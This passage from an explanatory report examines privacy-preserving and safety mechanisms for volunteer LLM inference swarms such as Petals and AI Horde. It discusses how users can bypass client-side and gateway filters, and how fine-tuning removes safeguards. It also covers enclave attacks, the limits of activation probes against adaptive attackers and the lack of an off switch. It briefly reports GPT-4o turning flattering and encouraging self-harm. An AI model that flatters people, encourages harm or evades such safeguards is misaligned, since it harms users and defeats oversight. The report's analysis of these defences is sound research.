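*Hidden No More* also includes a defence, which the same researchers describe separately in *Cascade* (2025). Cascade gives each server the activations for only some of the tokens. Most of the computation in a transformer layer is done on each token separately, so the servers can do it without the rest of the prompt. Attention combines data from different tokens, so extra machines each receive data from two groups of tokens, compute part of the result and send it back.

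A server has to guess the missing tokens to read the whole prompt. For Gemma 2, with its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, Thomas and colleagues calculate that filling a gap of five tokens could take about 10²⁷ attempts. They also trained a model to fill the gaps from context and scored how closely its output overlapped with the real prompt, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.70 with four servers that each held single, scattered tokens, and 0.22 with eight servers that held blocks of eight tokens.

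The protection is incomplete because each server can still read its own tokens. With eight servers and blocks of eight tokens, each server sees an eighth of the prompt, and a block is long enough to contain a full name or a phone number. The protection also depends on the servers not pooling their tokens, which they could easily do if one person owned several of them. Thomas and colleagues do not claim that Cascade is provably secure.

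Cascade's advantage over Puma, a system with cryptographic guarantees, is speed. With the small language model BERT-Large and a 128-token text, Cascade took 1.58 seconds on 18 machines, while Puma took 73.72 seconds. Ordinary inference took 0.27 seconds. In a swarm, however, every server that processes tokens also needs the weights for its layers. A model with 22 stages would need eight servers per stage, or 176 in total, plus the machines that compute attention.

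### Secret sharing

In secret sharing, a client splits each number into two random-looking parts, called shares, and gives one to each of two servers. Suppose the client wants to hide 7 and 5 while the servers compute 3 × 7 + 2 × 5. The servers know the weights, 3 and 2, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of each result.

1. The client picks 62 at random as the first share of 7. The other share is 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which ends in 07. In the same way, it splits 5 into 81 and 24.
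2. Server A receives 62 and 81. It computes 3 × 62 + 2 × 81 = 348 and returns 48.
3. Server B receives 45 and 24. It computes 3 × 45 + 2 × 24 = 183 and returns 83.
4. The client adds 48 and 83 to get 131, and keeps 31, which is the correct answer.

Server A learns nothing from 62, because the other share could turn it into any number from 0 to 99. If the two servers combined their shares, they could recover both secrets immediately.

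Matrix products with public weights consist entirely of sums like this one, so each server can compute its part alone. Other steps, such as softmax, don't split this way, and in most systems the servers have to exchange many messages to compute them. This makes the method very slow. Thomas and colleagues report that Puma takes about 55 minutes to run Llama 2 7B once on a 128-token prompt. For a model of the same size, Lin and colleagues cite about 8 minutes per token with BumbleBee, which combines secret sharing with computing on encrypted numbers. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 40 hours.

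### Two servers that must not collude

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a much faster protocol for open-weights models. The client uses two servers. As long as they don't collude, neither learns anything about the prompt, even by deviating arbitrarily from the protocol. The client can also verify the result, using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.

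The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system for private inference that offers no verification. The servers do no more work than they would to run the model normally. To use Llama 2 70B, the client needs 179 MB of storage, which would fit on a phone, while running the model itself takes 140 GB.

Users of this protocol have to trust that the two servers are separate. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) note in *Maverick* that verification also depends on a trusted party to prepare the published information, and that this party must not collude with the server that does the computing. The servers also need more memory than most volunteers' machines have, since the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model don't fit on a gaming card. Gupta and colleagues designed the protocol for two servers, not for two chains of servers.

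Strangers have no technical way to prove that they aren't colluding. Two servers that secretly swap their data return the same correct results as two that don't. The servers can swap data over a private channel, or store it and combine it years later. In an open swarm, one person may also run both servers under different names. If one owner had a tenth of the servers and the client picked two at random, that owner would receive both halves of about one prompt in 100. An owner with half the servers would receive both halves of about one in four.

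The prompt stays private if at least one of the two server operators doesn't share their data. A user could send one half to a known organization under a contract that forbids sharing, and the other half to a volunteer. This makes collusion less likely, but the user's privacy depends on that organization rather than on the swarm.

Private inference can also reduce the computation needed to check a server's work, because a server that can't read its input has more trouble faking a plausible result. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a check that runs on top of SIGMA. The check was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof at the time for one pass through Llama 2 7B, though its guarantees are weaker.

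### Masking the prompt from a single server

Merbaum and colleagues' own system, Maverick, avoids the problem of collusion by using only one server. To have the server multiply 7 by 3 without revealing the 7, the client adds a random mask, such as 55, and sends 62. The server returns 186, and the client subtracts 3 × 55 = 165 to get 21. With large matrices, multiplying the mask by the weights would normally take the client as much work as the original calculation, so Maverick builds each mask from a few entries of a public table whose products with the weights are already known. The client also checks every product and computes the remaining steps, such as softmax, itself.

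Because the client needs each result before it can continue, every token requires many round trips. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend the private mode only for machines with a very fast connection, such as two cards in the same data centre. An 80-layer model such as Llama 2 70B would take at least 8 seconds per token over a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip, even with one exchange per layer. The client must also store a large amount of precomputed data, which Merbaum and colleagues call a key bottleneck.

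Maverick is more practical over the internet without the masks. The server then sees the prompt, but the client can still verify the answer, and each request takes a single round trip. A laptop without a separate graphics card generated 7 to 15 tokens per second this way with the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

Trusted hardware could protect both the prompt and the integrity of the answer. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, an enclave can also produce a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. This process is called remote attestation, and it typically works as follows:

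1. The processor computes a hash of the software in the enclave.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
4. If they match, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.

If the hash also covers the model's weights, a valid attestation shows that the server is running the named model. In a swarm, every server in the chain would need an enclave, because one unprotected server could read or change the activations.

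Confidential computing on GPUs extends this protection to the graphics card. It slows inference far less than cryptographic methods do. Lin and colleagues cite PipeLLM, a system that reduces throughput by less than 20 per cent for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. In *Private Inference*, Phala, a company that sells such a service, claims an overhead of 5 to 15 per cent.

Most volunteers probably couldn't offer confidential computing. Phala lists the H100, H200 and B300, all data-centre cards, and its system also needs a server processor with Intel's TDX protection. Lin and colleagues note that even many commercial clusters contain older chips without such security features. A user shouldn't assume that a gaming card supports it unless the manufacturer documents that support for that card.

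### When the volunteer owns the machine

Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show that a machine's owner can defeat these protections. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did so with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000. They extracted the secret attestation-signing keys from an Intel machine that the attestation system still rated as fully trusted. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work on an unprotected graphics card, and extracted other secret keys from an enclave on a recent AMD server processor.

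Such an attack breaks both privacy and integrity. The client receives a valid signature and sends its prompt, but cannot tell that the owner can read the prompt or run a different model. An owner with a stolen key can also sign false attestations for any number of other computers, so someone who runs many Sybil identities would need to break only one machine to make them all look trustworthy.

Intel and AMD say they never meant their products to withstand such physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that these attacks remain outside the scope of its protections. It also names two earlier ones, Wiretap and Battering RAM, which affected an older generation of processors. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any fixes, and gave the same answer to a different physical attack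 in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD has made at least one exception, releasing updates in December 2025 for a flaw that also required physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

This position is reasonable for a data centre, where guards and locked doors keep attackers away from the machines. In a volunteer swarm, the enclave is supposed to keep out the person who has physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's server processors that doesn't even require physical access. It lets whoever controls the host machine read and change the protected memory and forge attestations, and the researchers reported a success rate of 100 per cent.

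An enclave still makes spying harder, because a computer's owner can no longer simply save the activations that arrive. This may deter a curious volunteer, but not someone who would spend $1,000 to read other people's prompts.

Chuang and colleagues expect physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update. Some networks have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only specific processors at known, secure locations. Either rule would exclude a volunteer's home computer, even if the volunteer is honest.

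## Deciding where a safety filter or monitor can run

The methods for checking answers or hiding prompts don't stop a user from asking a swarm for help with something harmful. A safety filter could block such requests or the answers to them, and a monitor could watch for misuse and raise an alarm. Either could run in the client, at a gateway or on the servers. Developers can also train the model to refuse.

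| Place | What it can see | Who can remove or avoid it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The prompt and answer as text | The user | Users who want it |
| Gateway | The text, and often who sent it | The operator, or a user who connects to the servers directly | The public and the volunteers, against requests that pass through it |
| Servers | Activations | Each server's owner | The same people, if enough owners take part |
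| The model's training | Everything the model processes | Anyone who can change the weights | The public, while the weights stay unchanged |

### Filters in the client

In Petals, only the client handles text, so a filter there could read the full prompt and answer, and could stop an answer partway through.

The user controls the client, so they can disable a filter that runs there. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters released alongside open weights as valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Petals' code is also public, and a server receives the same kind of numbers whether or not the client ran a filter.

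A client-side filter suits people who want one, such as a school that manages its pupils' computers or a developer who builds an application on a swarm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) says such developers are often the final link in putting safety policies into practice. It adds that most closed models served by companies already come with filters for prompts and answers, so the lack of standard tools mainly affects developers who use open models.

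Petals' developers saw little need for restrictions. In the ethics statement of their 2022 paper, Borzunov and colleagues foresaw no direct harm beyond giving more people access to models trained on unfiltered web text. They argued that the models were already public and that others could offer access anyway. This argument is weaker for people who could not run such a large model themselves, who are the people Petals exists to serve. An early version of Petals' introductory documentation asked people to use the public swarm for research and to check each model's terms of use, but Petals relied on users to comply.

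### Filters at a gateway

A gateway receives the text of each request and can run a filter that its users can't switch off. In Petals' chat application, the gateway is a separate program that receives the user's text from the web page and runs the Petals client. Whoever operates that program could filter everything that passes through it, but anyone else can bypass it by running their own client and connecting to the same servers.

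Operators can also offer a particular model only through a gateway. When Petals added Falcon 180B in version 2.2.0, it at first offered the model only in its chat application, because of uncertainty about the model's licence rather than safety concerns.

AI Horde's gateway is harder to avoid. Volunteers run whole models on their machines, which fetch jobs from a central service, so every request goes through that service. Under its privacy policy, AI Horde may record users' internet addresses and prompts (AI Horde, 2024). However, it doesn't require an account, and anonymous users just get the lowest priority. In *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?*, the network's founder, dbzer0, writes that an open service can't control who uses it without giving up its openness or adding so much moderation that it would have to close.

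Anyone can also set up a separate horde, according to AI Horde's glossary. It would not share users or workers with the official one, so someone who wanted an unfiltered service would have to find their own volunteers. The official horde's filter protects its volunteers, but it can't stop people from running the same models elsewhere.

### AI Horde's filter for child abuse imagery

AI Horde has banned sexual images of children from the start, and enforcing the ban has shown how much work a filter can require. According to dbzer0's *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, the central service first compared every prompt with a large set of forbidden text patterns. The image models also responded to misspellings and other languages that the patterns missed, so the founder spent weeks extending the patterns as users found new wordings.

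The project then added a second check, which runs on the volunteers' own machines. After a worker generates an image, another model scores how well it matches words that indicate a child and words that indicate sexual content. The worker blocks the image only if it finds both, and certain wording in the prompt makes the check slightly stricter. dbzer0 reports few false alarms, mostly with anime images, but gives no error rates. The aim was to frustrate persistent offenders, not to catch every image. AI Horde's FAQ mentions both the pattern filter and the image check.

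This second check is possible because each worker produces a complete image. A server in the middle of a chain never has the finished answer, so it can't run a comparable check on text.

Filters on volunteers' machines also depend on the software the volunteers install. The image check is part of AI Horde's *horde-safety*, a library written for the project's standard worker program. An earlier filter for sexual images stopped working when the project changed that program. dbzer0's *NSFW filter is back!* announced its return and said volunteers no longer had a reason to keep the old version.

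For text, AI Horde's code library includes default rules that would censor sexual content, hate speech, violence and self-harm, but this doesn't show that workers apply them. In a reply below the post on the image filter, someone who appears to be dbzer0 says the network has almost no filters besides the one for child abuse imagery.

Other networks put the responsibility on the user. The *Use and Privacy Policy* of AI Power Grid, a public network for text and images, lists prohibited uses and makes users solely responsible for what they generate.

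### Classifiers that read activations

A server in a chain could look for misuse without reconstructing the prompt. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize harmful requests from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a token's activations by a learned weight and adds the results to score the token. It then averages the scores over the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold. This takes very little computation because the model has already produced the activations.

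*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes reading one layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate security work. The best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Gemini to classify only the 8 per cent of prompts with the most uncertain probe results produced fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

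Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 each and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05, so a probe that averages scores can miss a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead. Google now uses probes informed by this work in Gemini. They did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

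*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that checks the model's answer as well as the request. The team built it for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates its score at every token, so it can flag a harmful request, lower its score if the model refuses, and raise it again if the model later starts to help.

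Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages and chose a threshold at which it flagged at most 5 per cent of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. It detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for a separate language model that read the text. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on an extra graphics card reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6 per cent.

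They also replayed earlier attacks on Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it before the answer ended. But attackers can't adjust their prompts to get past the probe in a replay, so this result doesn't contradict Kramár and colleagues' warning.

### Running a probe in a swarm

None of these tests was run in a swarm, and nobody seems to have published a test of a probe in one. Memory would not be the main obstacle, because Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters, which take up 0.7 MB at 16 bits.

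A bigger difficulty is that each server holds only some of the layers. The method in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) judges a prompt from activations at several depths, so a server that holds three of BLOOM's 70 layers could not run it alone. The Petals client receives the activations at every boundary between stages, but it belongs to the user whose requests need checking. A probe that reads a single middle layer fits better because any server with that layer could run it. Someone would still have to train the probe for that model and test whether it works with the 8-bit compression and mixed hardware of a volunteer swarm.

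Raising an alarm would be easier than blocking a request. If a tenth of the servers ran a probe suited to their own layers, a randomly chosen chain of 22 servers would include at least one with a probe 90 per cent of the time. But if that server refused to continue, the Petals client would replace it as if it had crashed. The request would fail only if every available server for those layers refused.

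It is also unclear who would respond to an alarm. Petals has no central operator, and a server's owner may know nothing about the user beyond a network address. The owner could refuse further requests from that address, but the user could switch to other servers.

### Safeguards in the weights

Refusals that developers train into a model work wherever the original weights run, and nobody has to read the prompt to enforce them. But anyone who can download the weights can change them. Casper and colleagues report that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have published thousands of text models modified to remove them.

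Keeping the original weights on the servers doesn't fully protect a model's safeguards. Petals clients can still fine-tune the model with adapters, and Casper and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

Dangerous knowledge may be harder to restore if the model never learned it. Casper and colleagues review attempts to remove dangerous material from training data and find that leaving out whole fields of science gives more lasting protection than removing toxic text or trying to shape the model's willingness to refuse. One filtering method needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. It is unclear how well filtering would work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

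Only the model's developer can filter the training data, and only before release. People who run a swarm can choose a model trained on filtered data, but they can't add this protection themselves.

### The conflict between privacy and monitoring

Methods that hide a prompt from servers also hide misuse. With secret sharing, for example, an ordinary probe would have nothing to detect. Disguising activations by transforming them could also make a probe unreliable, since it was trained on normal activations. A filter inside an enclave could check the prompt without revealing it to the machine's owner, unless the owner breaks into the enclave.

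Without such protection, servers can monitor requests by running a probe on the model's activations, but their owners can also recover most of the prompt from those activations. An owner might look only at the probe's score, but the user cannot confirm this.

In AI Horde, the central service can link a prompt to an account, while a volunteer's worker receives the prompt without any information about who sent it. The volunteer can therefore reject certain content, and the central service can act against the account. Users have to trust the central service and any other service they use to reach it. AI Horde's glossary warns that an intermediary such as a chat bot can read requests and store the user's access key.

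Monitoring individual requests also raises legal questions. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that it affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology.

### What volunteers can know about their machines' use

An AI Horde volunteer can set a list of blocked words, and their worker will refuse prompts that contain them. This gives volunteers some control over what their machines produce, for which they may face legal consequences. A reply below dbzer0's post says volunteers run "very real risks" if anyone finds images indistinguishable from child abuse material on their machines.

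A Petals volunteer would have to reconstruct other people's prompts to find out what their machine is helping with, which is what users fear.

A probe would help only partly. If a server handled 2,000 harmless requests a day, a probe that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them would raise 100 false alarms. The real number might be lower, because Alfano and colleagues set their threshold using difficult examples. Even so, the volunteer could not tell whether an alarm was justified without reading the prompt.

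Volunteers who want to avoid this choice can decide which model to host, join a private swarm with people they know, or choose a network whose gateway filters requests before they arrive.

### The No-Off Problem

A company can shut down a dangerous model that runs in its own data centres, but a swarm has no equivalent off switch. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that a decentralized model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all of it between them.

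A small share of the swarm can be enough to keep the model running. BLOOM can run on 22 servers, so about 180 of the 206 in Borzunov and colleagues' simulation could leave without stopping it, provided the rest held all its layers. If every server for one stage left, the model would stop until other servers took over the missing layers.

Long describes Protocol Learning, a future kind of network in which strangers train a large model together and receive part-ownership of it. This payment would help the network grow. Long notes that volunteer computing peaked at 1.2 exaflops (1.2 billion billion calculations per second) in 2020, when the Folding@home project was searching for COVID-19 drugs. The chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could reach about 350 exaflops. Bitcoin mining, which pays its participants, used about 70 times as much power as those chips would. This shows how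 much equipment payment can attract, but not that mining equipment could train a language model.

Payment would also make the model harder to stop, because participants would lose income by switching off their machines and newcomers could earn money by joining. A model that was persuasive enough might recruit more participants.

Better checks on participants' work could make a dangerous training run harder to stop. If a network relied on occasional audits and deposits, outsiders could spend money to disrupt the run by submitting bad work. Long considers this a possible emergency measure. If the network could detect every false result at little cost, the only remaining option might be to physically disrupt its communications.

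### Does decentralization reduce risk overall?

Long nevertheless concludes that Protocol Learning would reduce risk overall. Control over advanced AI would be less concentrated in a few companies and countries, and developers would have less reason to race one another if cooperation produced the largest models. Training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden flaws. Because nobody could extract the complete weights, nobody could remove the safeguards without going through the network's shared decision-making process. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops this approach, and so has an interest in the conclusion.

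The argument about safeguards doesn't apply to swarms like Petals, because anyone can download the weights they use. Long leaves the technical details of keeping weights inside the network to later work. Publishing the training data would help outsiders examine a model, but people who run a swarm on an existing model can't control what the model's developer disclosed.

Casper and colleagues make the opposing case about open weights in general, arguing that people can change them, use them without oversight and spread copies that nobody can recall. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

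A developer loses the ability to switch off an open-weight model when it releases the weights, before any swarm runs the model. Closing a swarm would only cut off people who lack the hardware to run the model themselves. A swarm lets more people use a large model, but how much additional harm this causes is unknown.

François and colleagues are more optimistic about openness, arguing that it improves safety by letting independent researchers examine models and different communities develop their own safeguards. Casper and colleagues also value the research that open weights allow, but the two groups are partly concerned with different people. Better open tools help developers who want to prevent misuse, but they don't restrain people who run a model without them, and those people are the harder problem in a swarm that anyone can join.

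### Who is responsible under the law

Much regulation of advanced AI applies to training. Ansari compares three sets of rules and finds that none of their computing thresholds covers inference, the running of a finished model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A US order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but the government has since revoked it. The UK's approach is voluntary. A swarm that only runs an existing model would therefore not cross these thresholds, however many people used it.

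The AI Act also assigns duties by role. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even for free. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

These definitions fit some participants in a swarm better than others. The organization that released the weights is the most obvious provider of the model. A gateway that offers a chat service under its own name might count as the provider of a system. A business that uses the service for its work might be a deployer, but someone chatting at home generally would not be. The definitions don't mention a volunteer who runs three of a model's 70 layers for strangers, so it is unclear whether the volunteer is a provider, a deployer or neither.

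Ansari's framework separates the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user who sends requests and the person who fine-tunes it or builds tools around it. In a swarm, many people share the deployer's role, and one person can be a user, a server owner and a fine-tuner at the same time. Ansari also cites earlier legal work arguing that the AI Act places duties on developers but leaves responsibility for harm during deployment largely unresolved. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organization, says that hosting services and application developers can help prevent harm but are often overlooked.

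Regulators could require whoever serves a model to monitor its use. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already rely on technology in commercial use. But Ansari assumes a cooperative deployer and users with limited skills, and draws on evidence from four commercial vendors. Ansari treats open-weights models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on an outside platform may survive.

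Another proposal would make companies that rent out computing power identify their customers, much as banks do. In a volunteer swarm, this duty would fall on thousands of individuals who may never learn who sent a request. Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market initially avoids this by making one operator responsible for delivery and payment. That operator would later hand over accounting, audits and payments to other participants, until the network could survive losing any single operator. Lin and Zhang don't say who would then decide which requests to refuse.

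A central service also gives authorities someone to contact. AI Horde's privacy policy lists Luxembourg as the service's country and allows it to disclose personal data when a court or government agency makes a valid request. In Petals, nobody could receive such a request on behalf of the whole swarm or enforce a decision across it.
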